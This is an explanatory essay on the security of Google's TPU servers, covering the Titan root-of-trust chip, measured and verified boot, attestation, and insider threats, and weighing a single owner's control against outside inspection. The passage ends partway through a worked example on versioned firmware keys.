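# Google's TPU host stack and Titan root of trust: a smaller trusted base or a less auditable one?

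## Trusted bases, roots of trust and the parts of a TPU server

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an accelerator chip that Google designs for training and running AI models. Google also designs the servers that hold these chips, much of the software that drives them, and Titan, a security chip that checks a machine's firmware (the low-level code stored on its circuit boards) before the machine starts. Google therefore controls most of what happens inside a TPU server. This may make the server safer, because fewer parties could weaken it, but it may also mean that everyone else has to rely on Google's assurance that it is safe.

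The models on these servers are valuable, and so are the conversations people have with them. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan report in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) that every generation of Gemini, Google's own model family, runs on TPUs. Anthropic (2026) said in April, when it announced a larger TPU order, that its Claude models run partly on TPUs and partly on chips from Amazon and Nvidia. Google is Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor. In its share prospectus, quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warns that such suppliers may "gain insight" into how its business runs. The warning is only about business plans, but rented TPUs also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

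Encryption does not remove the problem, because the hardware running a model needs both the weights and the user's input in readable form to multiply them. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges them too immature for models of this size. So whoever controls the machine running a model can, in principle, read its weights and its users' data.

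### One request through a TPU server

In Ironwood, the TPU generation Google released in 2025, each host has four TPU chips, and a rack of these hosts, which Google calls a cube, has 64 (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025, *From silicon to softmax*). The host's ordinary processor and the TPUs sit in separate trays. The rack slides in *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) show the trays connected by a cable carrying PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices.

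Here, "TPU host" means the physical server. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* uses the term for a virtual machine, a computer defined in software, which a customer rents with full administrative rights. The physical server underneath matters more for security, because whoever controls it can usually control the virtual machine too.

A user's prompt reaches the host through its network card. Software on the host's CPU decrypts the prompt, turns the text into numbers and passes them to a runtime library, the code that compiles the model's program and operates the TPU. According to Google Cloud, the host then streams the data into an "infeed" queue, and the TPU moves it into its own high-bandwidth memory. The TPU's matrix units load weights and data from that memory and put the results in an "outfeed" queue, which the host reads back into its own memory. The host turns the results into text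 and sends the answer out through the network card. Unless the operator adds special protection, both the prompt and the answer are readable in the host's memory during this process.

The weights crossed PCIe to the TPUs earlier, when the operator loaded the model. Operators seldom send them again between requests, because PCIe is slow. JAX's *How to Think About TPUs* gives its speed on the older TPU v4 as 16 gigabytes a second each way, nearly a hundred times slower than the chip's own memory.

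A large model does not fit on one host. A host's four Ironwood chips have 192 GiB of memory each, or 768 GiB in total, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 930 GiB. The operator has to split the model across hosts, and the chips then exchange intermediate results over dedicated inter-chip links that bypass the host CPU. These links can join up to 9,216 Ironwood chips, and traffic beyond that group goes through the network cards again.

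With this arrangement, an intruder on one host may find only a slice of the weights on its TPUs, but a defence that covers only the host CPU does not protect the traffic between chips. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* states that Google encrypts customer data that crosses its data-centre switches, and that some machine-learning infrastructure uses proprietary transport security. That phrase does not specify what protects the links between TPUs.

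Two more parts, the boot flash and the baseboard management controller, never handle the prompt but can compromise every part that does. The boot flash is a memory chip that holds the first replaceable code the machine runs after power-on. Malicious code there runs before the operating system, can alter it, and survives its reinstallation. Google Cloud says such code might come from a compromised manufacturer, interception in transit, or an insider's update. The baseboard management controller is a small separate computer on the motherboard, with its own firmware and network connection, that operators use to restart, monitor and repair the server remotely. An attacker who takes it over may gain a path to the main machine that the operating system cannot detect.

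### Checking what a machine has started

Whatever checks a machine could itself be corrupt, so the chain of checks has to start with something trusted without being checked. This is called a root of trust, which one definition in NIST's *roots of trust* describes as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted" (NIST is the US standards institute). In practice, the starting point is seldom a single object. Google's open boot-checking code, vboot, treats a read-only portion of the boot flash as its root, but coreboot's *vboot* documentation also assumes that the compiler inserts no extra code, the CPU carries out its reset sequence as documented, and the flash returns only what was programmed into it.

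From the root, a machine can check later code in two ways. An example adapted from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet engineering document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that sets out the standard vocabulary, is a simple computer with start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. In verified boot, the read-only code checks the digital signature on the bootloader, and the bootloader checks the signature on the kernel. If a signature is missing or wrong, the machine does not start that code. In measured boot, each stage computes a cryptographic hash of the next one, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes, and stores it where later code cannot alter it. Measurement does not by itself stop any code from running.

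If an attacker installs a kernel they built themselves, verified boot halts the machine, while measured boot lets the kernel run but records it. If the attacker instead installs last year's official kernel, which has a known vulnerability, its signature is still valid, so verified boot accepts it unless the owner has revoked that version. But its measurement differs from the current kernel's, so anyone who sees the measurement can detect the substitution. Google's production machines use both methods.

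A measurement is useful to another party only if that party can trust the report of it. Attestation is a report of measurements, signed with a key that the machine's root of trust protects. A verifier compares the report with reference values, the list of measurements it will accept. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes how Google's verifier also puts a fresh random number in each request, so that a machine cannot replay an old answer. The answers travel through the management controller, which can withhold them but cannot forge the signatures. The result must also affect what happens next, because, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out, security does not improve if the verifier only files the result in a log that nobody reads.

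Birkholz and colleagues separate the roles of vouching for the hardware, supplying the reference values, judging a machine's report and acting on that judgement. One organisation may hold them all. On its Titan-equipped machines, Google designs the root of trust, sets the expected measurements and runs the service that checks the reported measurements against them. Google can use the result to check its own fleet, but outsiders learn only what Google chooses to share.

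Attestation of the boot process shows which software a machine started, but approved software may still let an administrator read everything in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is an area whose memory the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system kernel. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside the TEE and can attest to the code running there. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a version in which people with privileged access to the host, storage or network should not be able to see model weights through normal platform control. It does not cover physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) or flaws in the inference code itself.

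A TEE on the CPU also doesn't cover the accelerator, where prompts and weights have to go. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. The accelerator can have its own protected mode, as Nvidia's H100 does, or engineers can extend the CPU's protected area to include an ordinary accelerator.

### Who the attacker is

The trusted base of a system is all the hardware, firmware, software and authorities whose failure or betrayal would break a stated security property. The definition in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* covers only the mechanisms that enforce a security policy. A note in ATIS's telecommunications glossary entry, *trusted computing base (TCB)*, adds that enforcement also depends on correct inputs to the policy. People and institutions supply those inputs, so they belong in the base too. The contents of the base depend on the security property and the attacker, so no system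 has just one trusted base.

Take one property: nobody except Anthropic can read the weights of a Claude model on TPUs that it rents in Google's cloud.

If the attacker is another tenant (a customer of the same cloud), the property depends on how well Google isolates customers from each other. Some of the usual risks are smaller on Ironwood because each virtual machine occupies a full host and all four of its chips, according to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*. A hostile tenant could still attack over the network or try to tamper with a machine's firmware before the next customer uses it. The trusted base includes Google's isolation software, its firmware checks and its entire staff. Trusting the staff is a mild assumption here, since Google wants to keep tenants apart as much as its customers do.

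If the threat includes a rogue administrator, the property has to hold even when any one employee is malicious. Google Cloud divides such insiders into those with physical access, who might steal a drive, freeze a memory module to preserve its contents or plug in a malicious device, and those with logical access, who might log in to a host or push old firmware with known vulnerabilities. The property then depends on the controls that limit employees rather than on any one employee: Titan's refusal of unauthorised firmware, the attestation check before a machine receives work, and a rule that no single account can carry out dangerous actions alone. The rest of the staff stay in the trusted base, because the rule fails if enough of them collude.

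Google's list of threats to its infrastructure includes insiders and outside hackers, but not Google as an organisation. Yet a government could compel the company to act against a customer, or its own management could decide to. The attacker would then control Titan, the reference values, the verifier and the approval rules. The machine could correctly attest to a malicious build, and Google's verifier would pass it because Google would have approved that build. Trusted Computing Group reaches the same conclusion about a state that forces a provider to deploy compromised software, since outsiders learn nothing useful from a hash they cannot interpret. The only parts that help are those that someone else controls or can inspect. A separate chip vendor helps because the provider and vendor would have to collude, but this safeguard weakens as cloud companies make more of their own chips.

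The third case is narrower for Gemini. Google owns the weights, so it makes no sense to protect them from Google, and only the users' data is at stake.

### What "smaller" can mean

A "smaller" trusted base can mean different things. It may mean less code, which leaves fewer places for a bug to break the property. A TEE aims at this, and Trusted Computing Group credits it with removing the host's operating system and BIOS (the start-up firmware) from the base. It may also mean that fewer companies have authority over the machine, which Google achieves by designing the TPU and Titan itself. Or it may mean that fewer people can change the machine, as when every risky change needs a second person's approval.

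A change can shrink the trusted base by one measure without shrinking it by another. If Google replaces a supplier's firmware with its own, the base includes one fewer company, but the amount of code may stay the same or grow. Requiring a second approver reduces the number of people who can act alone but does not remove any code or companies. Moving a workload into a TEE on an Intel or AMD processor removes a lot of code from the base but makes the workload's security depend on the processor maker's design and keys.

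A system is auditable if someone outside the company can check it, and none of this makes that possible. Outsiders can audit a large operating system if its source code is public, but they may have no way to examine a tiny security chip with secret firmware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that restrictions on staff are especially hard to confirm from outside. For Nitro, Amazon's system for keeping its own operators out of customers' machines, a third party checked the restrictions.

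The Trusted Computing Group describes two ways to establish trust in software. A vendor can submit to one vetted audit on which all its customers rely, or it can publish the programs it deploys and record them in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can change without detection. The log prevents an operator from hiding that it deployed a malicious build, but does not guarantee that anyone has read the software.

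## The case for one owner and the case for outside inspection

In a paper on Titanium, Google explains why it designs its own security hardware. Titanium is a wider architecture that includes Titan, custom motherboards, and processors that handle encryption. The paper lists transparency among its principles and does not defend secrecy, but in the design it describes, Google makes or approves nearly every check. People who favour a single owner think this makes the machines safer, while those who favour outside inspection reply that nobody outside Google can tell whether it does.

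### The threats behind Titanium's design

One of Google Cloud's five design principles is to have no single point of failure, even inside a chip. Another is to treat the chip package as the security perimeter. The keys that protect data stay inside the package, and Google distrusts every cable, connector and circuit-board trace because someone with access to the board could read data from them. A third, "zero trust", assumes that some chips and accounts will be compromised, so an attacker who takes over one machine should still have to break further barriers and steal more credentials to reach other machines or regions.

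The fourth principle is transparency, which Google says it pursues through open-source projects and by disclosing its research. The last is to keep physical and logical defences independent. For example, metal detectors at a data centre may catch someone leaving with a drive, but encryption should protect the data even if the drive gets out.

The paper divides attackers into three classes, which include the two kinds of insider described earlier:

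- **Insiders with physical access** are technicians and contractors who have a legitimate reason to open the machines. Google's motherboards leave out debugging ports and other connectors that such a person might use. If someone rewrites the boot flash, Titan still reports a measurement of what is on it, and Google's systems should then block the machine.
- **Insiders with logical access** are the developers, reliability engineers and support staff who maintain the software. Google tries to keep them out of customers' environments altogether, and Titan rejects old firmware that Google has revoked.
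- **External attackers** often begin by taking over an employee's account. They can also rent a whole physical server and try to infect one of its components before the next customer arrives. Google restarts the entire machine between such customers and checks its measurements.

An outsider with a stolen staff account looks much like a rogue employee, so the controls on employees also protect against such outsiders. These controls depend more than any other part of the design on Google's ability to change its own systems, and the argument for a single owner begins with that ability.

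### The case for one owner

A company that buys its security hardware has to take the supplier's word for how it works. McCune and Altherr (2017), in *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, a Google white paper, made this complaint about Intel Boot Guard, which checks start-up code from within the processor. They found such mechanisms so opaque that it was hard to judge how much protection they gave or whether they could recover from a newly discovered flaw. Boot Guard also did not cover the firmware of the baseboard management controller or the network card.

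Google built its own chip, Titan. Google's engineers said at a chip conference that a trusted implementation meant having to "own and verify every piece from silicon to firmware", and that owning the chip allowed a better audit (Cutress, *Hot Chips 2018*, 2018). Google designed Titan's logic in-house to reduce the chance of a hardware backdoor, according to Savagaonkar and Porter (*Titan in depth*, 2017). If Google can read every layer, it can find and fix a flaw in any of them.

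One objection to the case for a single owner is that Google does not own every layer. Its hosts use other companies' processors, and some of its drives also come from outside. McCune and Altherr include Intel's management engine, a separate controller with its own firmware, among the things Titan can check without interpreting their contents. Titan can detect a change by comparing a value with the expected one, but this does not let Google read or repair the code.

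Google can reply that it can contain a component without owning it. According to Google Cloud, one of Google's own processors sits in front of third-party drives and filters the commands that reach them. Containment works for a drive, which only needs to hold encrypted data, but less well for a CPU, which has to handle the user's prompt in readable form. The premise of a single owner is closer to the truth for the TPU, since Google designs that chip itself.

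#### Other companies' keys and schedules

A company that designs its own hardware can also depend on fewer suppliers for security fixes. EntrySign is a flaw in how AMD's processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 check the signatures on microcode, the low-level updates that change how a processor carries out its instructions. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that updating the operating system cannot fully fix the flaw, and that a complete fix needs a BIOS upgrade from the computer's manufacturer. A cloud company that buys finished servers therefore depends on both AMD and the server manufacturer. Google designs many of its own boards, so it can presumably avoid at least the wait for the manufacturer.

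But an outside company's key can also be a safeguard. McCune and Altherr point out that if a machine has both Boot Guard and Titan, an attacker has to get past both, and an insider at only one company cannot defeat them. This protection disappears if one company controls both checks.

On its CPUs, Google has added its own check without removing the vendor's. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes Titan's signature check as a second line of defence if a processor's own microcode authentication turns out to be vulnerable. EntrySign later exposed this kind of failure at AMD. So for the host CPU, the best version of the argument for one owner supports having checks from two companies. A TPU may have no check from a second company, because Google designs both the accelerator and Titan.

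#### Patching a uniform fleet

The third argument is that one owner can fix vulnerabilities faster. Google Cloud says that its global infrastructure is "fairly homogeneous" and that this lets it apply controls automatically. If researchers find a vulnerability in the kernel that Google's machines use, Google releases a patched kernel, issues each machine new credentials that it can decrypt only if it has started the patched version, and revokes the old ones. Google Cloud says that a machine still running the old kernel then can't receive jobs or user data. The same method works for boot firmware and for Titan's own firmware. This would be much harder in a fleet with many suppliers, each with its own firmware and signing keys.

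However, fast patching only helps once somebody has found the flaw. Finding it may take much longer than patching it, and a closed stack limits who can look. Google would reply that it looks hard itself. It uses Syzkaller, an open-source tool that searches for kernel bugs by running the kernel on huge numbers of generated inputs, and its researchers found EntrySign. That is good evidence of their skill, but weaker evidence of how closely Google examines its own firmware, where rivals have less chance to expose flaws.

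#### Limits on employees

The last premise, that no employee can do much alone, has the most detail behind it. According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, most engineers cannot log in to a production machine. They send commands through a "safe proxy", which accepts only certain ones. A command that lists how much memory a service uses may run immediately, while one that deletes files needs a second person's approval.

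An engineer who needs broader powers can ask for temporary membership of the role that runs the service. They have to give a business reason, which for sufficiently sensitive services must refer to an ongoing emergency. Someone else has to approve the request, and the membership typically expires in less than a day. Google uses a system called Borg to assign jobs to its machines. A separate system, Binary Authorization for Borg, is meant to stop anyone from changing source code, running a program or configuring a job without peer review.

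The same paper describes exceptions. One person acting alone may open a shell on a machine if Google would otherwise be locked out of its own systems. Binary Authorization covers "the majority" of production workloads, but some experiments always run without it because reviews would slow them down. Services also adopt the strictest controls at different times.

Google limits the damage that these exceptions can do. It keeps the emergency keys offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records everything typed in an emergency session. It sorts workloads into four classes by sensitivity and tries to run each class on separate machines, so an unreviewed experiment should not share a machine with a critical service. Savagaonkar and Porter also describe how Titan can sign log entries together with a counter that only goes up. If an insider with full control of the machine deletes an entry, the gap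 in the numbers reveals the deletion.

This seems the strongest part of the case. The controls are specific, and a company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have left out the exceptions. But two colluding employees could still defeat many of the controls, as could one dishonest employee with a careless approver.

### The case for outside inspection

McCune and Altherr also made a good case for outside inspection, although they aimed it at other companies. They wrote that studying a vendor's boot protection required a business agreement with the vendor, which hindered independent researchers. They thought a separate security chip would be especially valuable if its design were open to inspection. People outside Google could now make the same case about much of Google's stack.

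Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes Apple's system for running AI models on users' data, makes the complaint more generally. A cloud provider may promise not to log what users type, but researchers usually can't check. Publishing the source code would not be enough, because a user's phone can't normally tell whether the server runs that code or a modified version.

#### Counting the code

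Google Cloud says Titan supports "a minimal trusted computing base". Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), which describes its private service for running Gemini, says the service minimises the number of components users have to trust. Neither source gives the amount of code in the trusted base. Without that figure, outsiders can't compare Google's trusted base with anyone else's or tell whether it is growing.

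Line count is arguably a poor guide to safety, since a very small program can contain a disastrous bug. A hired auditor can also read closed code, as NCC Group (2025) did when it spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute.

These are fair points, but Google is the one claiming that its trusted base is small, and it could support that claim without releasing its source code. Apple, for example, promises to publish the compiled software for every production version, so that researchers can measure it and take it apart, but publishes only some of the source code. Google has so far published cryptographic hashes of the programs used in Private AI Compute, but a hash does not reveal how large a program is or what it does. An audit reveals more, but only about the version the auditor saw, and Google updates the service frequently.

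#### One company writes, signs and judges the code

Google Cloud says its central management system sets what software each machine should have and records this in a signed policy. Google's verifier then checks the machine against that policy, so a malicious program that someone slips into the approved software will pass. Google acknowledges this, writing that attestation "is only as good as the infrastructure that builds that software".

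A single company can still divide control among several people. Google holds the signing key for Titan's firmware in an offline security module, and several people have to take part before anyone can use it. The people who write a program cannot approve it by themselves. An attacker would need help from several of these people, which is a serious obstacle.

Separating these jobs within a company protects it much more from its staff than from its leaders. Google's leadership could undo the separation by appointing different people. An independent organisation that had to approve the expected measurements, or could at least see them, would be harder for them to replace.

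#### Shared mistakes

Machines that run the same software share its bugs. On June 12, 2025, someone at Google changed a policy for the system that manages customers' quotas, and the new policy contained unintended blank fields. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the change spread worldwide "within seconds" and made the quota system crash repeatedly in every region.

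This was an outage, and the incident report's account of the fault describes no data leak. Google also has defences against bad updates. Google Cloud says that most attestation failures come from bugs in software releases, and that Google automatically stops a release if these failures start to rise. A mixed fleet has problems too, since an attacker can choose its weakest system.

Google had released the faulty quota code region by region, but this did not reveal the bug because no policy had triggered the code that failed. A gradual release catches bugs that cause visible failures. A flaw that lets an intruder read memory may cause no errors, and a machine with the flaw will pass attestation as long as it runs the approved version.

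Outside inspection may not solve this problem. More readers might find the flaw sooner, but if Google published all its code and kept running it everywhere, the machines would still fail together. That shared risk is a better argument for using different systems than for publishing the code of one.

#### Orders and changes of mind

A government may order Google to hand over a customer's data. Google Cloud says such requests are rare and that only its legal team can authorise access in response. The team checks that the request is lawful and tells the customer "when legally permitted", so in some cases the customer may not find out.

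Google could also change its policy. Its security papers carry a notice that its policies and systems may change, and Apple gives an example of how this might happen almost by accident. A new version of an AI service could record more than the old one did, and no outside researcher could detect it.

The best objection is that inspection doesn't stop any of this. Apple controls which software its servers run, so a court could order Apple to approve a malicious version. Google already offers customers ways to protect themselves, such as keeping their encryption keys with another company.

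Keeping the keys elsewhere protects stored data, but not the weights and prompts that a running model is using. Inspection may not prevent Apple from obeying an order, but it would make obeying in secret hard. Apple says its users' devices will send data only to servers running software listed in a transparency log, so a malicious version would have to appear there too. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software, so researchers might see the log entry before they could examine the software itself, but they would know something had changed.

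Bringing in a second company helps less with legal orders than with rogue employees, because two companies in the same country may have to obey the same court. InfoQ's *Private AI Compute Enables Google Inference with Hardware Isolation* quotes a commenter who points out that the maker of a trusted execution environment holds its keys and might share access if compelled.

### What Kerckhoffs' principle implies

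Google says that its infrastructure follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which people often cite as a reason to publish designs. August Kerckhoffs proposed six rules for military ciphers in 1883. Under the second, a system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

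Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. Different keys can easily be used in different places, so losing one does limited damage. Defenders can also calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key, but nobody can say how long an attacker will take to work out a design. Titan follows this advice in one respect, since each chip has its own secret and an attacker who extracts one cannot use it to impersonate other chips.

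Petitcolas also concludes that a security system should have few secrets and that they should be easy to replace. Google probably signs firmware with only a few keys, but they may not be easy to replace. The first code Titan runs is built into the chip and cannot change after manufacture. It includes the public key that the chip uses to check its factory setup firmware. If Titan checks its everyday firmware the same way, Google could not fully recover from a stolen signing key without replacing chips.

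None of this means that Google has to publish anything. Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, writes that the principle requires a system to be secure even if its design becomes public, and that whether to make it public is a separate decision. He thinks publication worked so well in cryptography because many people were able and willing to examine the systems, and because many others on the same side needed to build similar ones and could learn from the mistakes. Where neither is true, publishing may only help the enemy.

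Boot security seems to be a problem that other cloud companies share, and a community of researchers already studies it. Google has acted on this to some extent by contributing to OpenTitan, an open design for a root-of-trust chip, and to Caliptra, an open root of trust that sits inside a larger chip. Researchers could also examine the software that makes TPUs fast, but the companies best placed to learn from it are Google's competitors. Google may have good commercial reasons to keep that software closed, though these would not be security reasons.

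CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, notes that obscurity often works, and warns only against making it the main protection. Google could therefore keep the TPU's firmware secret and still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the firmware would remain secure if it leaked. But outsiders can't check this in advance. Schneier could not think of any cryptographic system developed in secret that turned out to have no flaws once it became public.

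Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes an attacker who does not have the key, and Google has the keys. If Google follows the principle, that supports its claim to be secure against outsiders, even those who steal the design, but it gives little assurance to a customer who is worried about Google itself. Publishing the design would not settle that worry, because the customer would still need evidence that Google's machines follow it.

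### An answer that depends on the attacker

This suggests that each side is right about a different attacker. If the threat is a rogue employee, the case for one owner is strong, because Google can enforce its controls across the fleet without asking another company's permission. Many of these controls also help against an external attacker, although outside researchers could find flaws that Google has missed. If the threat is Google itself, or a government that can give it orders, the same controls offer very little protection, because Google runs them.

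The distinction between a rogue employee and the owner is not always clear. A spy agency might recruit three engineers, or a senior manager might pressure staff into approving something without the company's knowledge. Between these cases and an official decision, Google's defences weaken gradually as more people, and more senior people, take part. The conditional view survives this objection, but it becomes a matter of degree. It would help to know how many people, in which jobs, would have to cooperate to read a customer's data on a TPU, but Google's papers do not give a number.

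A second objection is that customers can't choose who attacks them, so someone who sends a private message to an AI model would like protection from thieves, employees and the company at once. That is true, but different parties still need proof of different things. Google can inspect its own machines to check whether Gemini's weights are safe. Anthropic, as a tenant, also needs evidence about Google, and so does the person sending the message.

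A customer can also ask for both kinds of protection. Apple now runs some of its AI services on Google Cloud, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* requires roots of trust from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. Google's control over its own fleet is the only safeguard wherever Google offers neither a second root of trust nor a way to inspect the system.

The conditional view seems the most plausible of the three. It explains why Google's engineers and its critics can reach opposite conclusions about the same machines. But it leaves open how strong the protection is against any given attacker, and the two sides still disagree on five factual questions.

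### Five points in dispute

1. **What Titan really checks.** Titan examines the boot firmware of the processor it is paired with, and relies on later software to continue the chain of measurements. If that chain is complete, Google knows what each machine has started. If it has gaps, the argument for one owner loses much of its force even against insiders.

2. **Who sets the reference values.** The dispute is over whether internal approvals are enough of a check on Google's power to set them, or whether somebody outside the company should see or approve the values too.

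3. **How much code there is.** The case for one owner assumes that Google's trusted base is smaller than the alternatives. It may well involve fewer companies, but Google hasn't published enough for anyone to compare the amount of code.

4. **Whether the checks reach the TPU, and whether outsiders can confirm it.** Google Cloud says that Titan might be paired with a machine-learning accelerator, and names TPUs among the chips whose firmware Caliptra helps to protect. Google also says that it extended Titanium to TPU hardware from Trillium, the sixth generation, for Private AI Compute. It is a separate question whether an ordinary customer's TPU has the same protection, and what evidence that customer could ask for.

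5. **Whether outside inspection finds flaws that owners miss.** NCC Group's auditors found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' internet addresses from Private AI Compute, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, and Google's researchers found EntrySign in AMD's processors. In both cases, people from another organisation found something in a system that was already designed to be secure. What these cases can't tell us is how many flaws Google's own engineers find first and fix without announcing them.

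## How the Titan chip checks firmware and proves its identity

Titan is a small, low-power computer that can stop a much larger one from starting if the larger machine's firmware has the wrong signature. Google places Titan on the circuit board where it can do this. Titan can also sign a statement of what the machine started, and this signature can be trusted because of a secret that each chip creates in the factory.

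### The chip and its place on the board

According to Google Cloud, a Titan chip contains a secure processor, a coprocessor for encryption and hashing, a hardware random number generator, memory, and a "key hierarchy", in which the chip derives its keys from one secret. McLellan (2018), in *Google's Titan*, reports from a conference talk by Google's Scott Johnson that the processor is a 32-bit microcontroller. Its first code is in read-only memory, its updatable firmware is in flash, and its permanent settings are in fuses, which the chip can blow but never restore. The chip draws only 15 milliwatts, according to Cutress, who covered the same talk.

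A server's processor normally fetches its first code from the boot flash over the SPI bus, a simple link of a few wires. Google puts Titan on that link, between the processor and the flash, so it can read every byte of the boot firmware before the processor does. Google also connects Titan to the board's power and reset circuits, which lets it disable the machine at any time. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the standard security chip in many computers, is usually not on this link. Software sends it measurements and requests keys from it, but the machine can run any code until it needs one of those keys.

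Google Cloud says that Titan may sit in front of a CPU, a baseboard management controller or a machine-learning accelerator, but it does not name a TPU that has a Titan chip. McCune and Altherr say that Google also puts Titan on its own network cards. They describe designs in which Titan checks the firmware of the management controller, which then checks the CPU's firmware. In those designs, the trusted base for everything the CPU starts includes the management controller's firmware.

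Putting Titan in the middle of the SPI bus makes machines start more slowly. The bus was not designed for a chip there, so Google had to run it at a lower speed to give Titan time to examine the traffic. Add-on cards have a harder problem, because they must be ready when the host looks for its PCIe devices. McCune and Altherr wrote in 2017 that Google was narrowly meeting this deadline. Google first designed its boards to run with or without Titan in the path, in case the chip proved too slow or unreliable, but tests in production made the engineers confident enough to stop planning to run without it.

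### What happens at power-on

Google Cloud describes the start of a Titan-equipped machine in seven steps:

1. Titan holds the main processor in reset, so that it cannot run anything. Meanwhile Titan's own processor starts running its boot ROM, the code that the factory built permanently into the chip.
2. Titan tests its own memory, including the ROM, for signs of tampering.
3. The boot ROM checks the signature on Titan's updatable firmware. It also mixes the identity of that firmware into the key hierarchy, so different firmware ends up with different keys.
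4. The boot ROM loads the firmware.
5. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the contents of the main processor's boot flash. The processor can't read the flash until this check succeeds.
6. Titan releases the processor from reset, and the processor runs its boot firmware.
7. The boot firmware sets up the machine and may start further programs, such as the bootloader and the operating system. The processor can measure each of these and send the measurements to Titan.

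McLellan's account also describes a bootloader that runs between Titan's boot ROM and its firmware. The chip keeps two copies each of the bootloader and the firmware, so that Google can update one copy while the other runs. At each stage, Titan picks the newer copy and checks its signature. If the check fails, Titan tries the other copy, and if that fails too, it freezes. The fallback keeps a server usable after a failed update, but it also means a healthy chip may start older firmware.

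The last step is weaker than the others because Titan now depends on the processor to measure each program and report the result accurately. An attacker who takes over the boot firmware through a bug can send Titan the measurement of a normal operating system and start a different one.

Even after the machine has started, Titan checks the signature on any new boot firmware before the flash accepts it, which should stop an intruder from leaving a permanent backdoor there. Google's motherboards also have separate signals connecting the machine's roots of trust, one of which holds backup firmware for critical devices. Google Cloud says the latest boards can rebuild the entire machine from a single working Titan. This helps after an attack, but it also makes Titan's own firmware more important, because an attacker who controlled it might be able to corrupt the recovery.

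### First-instruction integrity and its limits

These steps provide what Google calls "first-instruction integrity", which means that Google can identify the software a machine started, beginning with the first instruction it ran. McCune and Altherr point out that the first instruction is surprisingly hard to define. They settle on the first data the machine loads from rewritable storage, which includes boot firmware, microcode patches and the firmware of Intel's management engine. This definition excludes code that the CPU's maker built permanently into the processor, which runs earlier and which Titan can't observe.

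The property also covers only the boot process. Suppose a server boots correctly on Monday, and on Thursday an intruder uses a kernel bug to change the kernel's code in memory. The boot flash is still intact, so Titan detects no change, and its measurements still describe Monday's clean boot. Restarting the machine removes the intruder's code, unless the intruder has also stored it somewhere that nobody measures. But the intruder could copy model weights or record a few hours of conversations before the restart.

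Titan also can't detect flaws in code that Google has signed. When asked at the 2018 talk where the next vulnerabilities lay, Google's speaker named software as the weakest link. That seems right for a TPU server, because the operating system, runtime library and network services all handle users' data long after Titan has finished its checks.

### How a chip gets its identity

Google has too many servers to check for counterfeits by eye, so it gives each Titan chip an identity at the factory, before the chip goes onto a board.

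This happens in a secure room at the company that assembles and tests the chips. Google Cloud says that the room has four cameras and that nobody is inside while the process runs. A machine presses each new chip onto a bed of metal contacts and connects it to a "Scribe", another Titan chip, which Google has covered in epoxy with unique markings that would show tampering. The process then runs as follows:

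1. The Scribe sends setup firmware to the new chip, which checks it with a public key in its ROM.
2. The new chip uses its random number generator to create a secret and burns it into its fuses. The Scribe never learns this secret.
3. The new chip derives a pair of keys from the secret. It puts the public key in a record called a personalization manifest, which it authenticates with a "class key" from its own logic design.
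4. The Scribe signs the manifest with its own key and sends it to a registry, a database that Google runs.

When a server later joins Google's network, Google checks the public key of the server's Titan chip against the registry. A counterfeit chip has no entry. If someone copies a genuine chip's public key into a counterfeit, the counterfeit still can't produce the matching signatures, because the private key depends on a secret inside the genuine chip.

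The Scribe is an obvious target because anyone who controlled its signing key could try to register counterfeit chips. It keeps the key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so a stolen Scribe loses its key once it is unplugged. To start work again, a Scribe must fetch an encrypted copy of the key from a Google service, and only that Scribe can decrypt it. Google creates the encrypted copy offline when it first registers the Scribe, at an in-person ceremony that requires a "k-of-n quorum", meaning that at least k of n authorised people must take part (for example, three out of five). Google Cloud does not give the actual numbers.

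Savagaonkar and Porter describe another quorum, a group of administrators who control certificates. When a Titan chip requests an identity certificate from Google's offline Titan certification authority, these administrators must direct the authority to check the request against the registry and issue the certificate. The chip's keys also depend on its firmware, so Google can issue certificates that only chips with patched firmware can use.

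Fuses also restrict what a chip can do at each point in its life. McLellan lists six states: raw, test, development, production, return for repair, and permanently disabled. The chip moves between them by blowing fuses, so it can never return to an earlier state. A development chip can't become a production one, and a production chip has no test features that an attacker could use to look inside. If Google returns a faulty chip for testing, its test features work again but its production features stop working.

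These precautions protect well against a dishonest factory worker or a single dishonest Google employee, but they offer less to customers, who would have to rely on Google's own registry to confirm that a Titan chip was genuine.

### A worked example of versioned keys

Old Titan firmware, like an old kernel, still has a valid signature after Google fixes a flaw in a newer version, so an attacker might try to reinstall it. To defend against this, Google gives each firmware version a different set of keys.

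Suppose Google's chips run Titan firmware 6, which has a flaw that lets an intruder extract secrets, and firmware 7 fixes it. When a chip starts, its bootloader checks the firmware's signature, reads the version number, and passes that number to the hardware that derives keys. According to Google, the hardware lets firmware with version X obtain keys for version X and every earlier version, but not for any later one.

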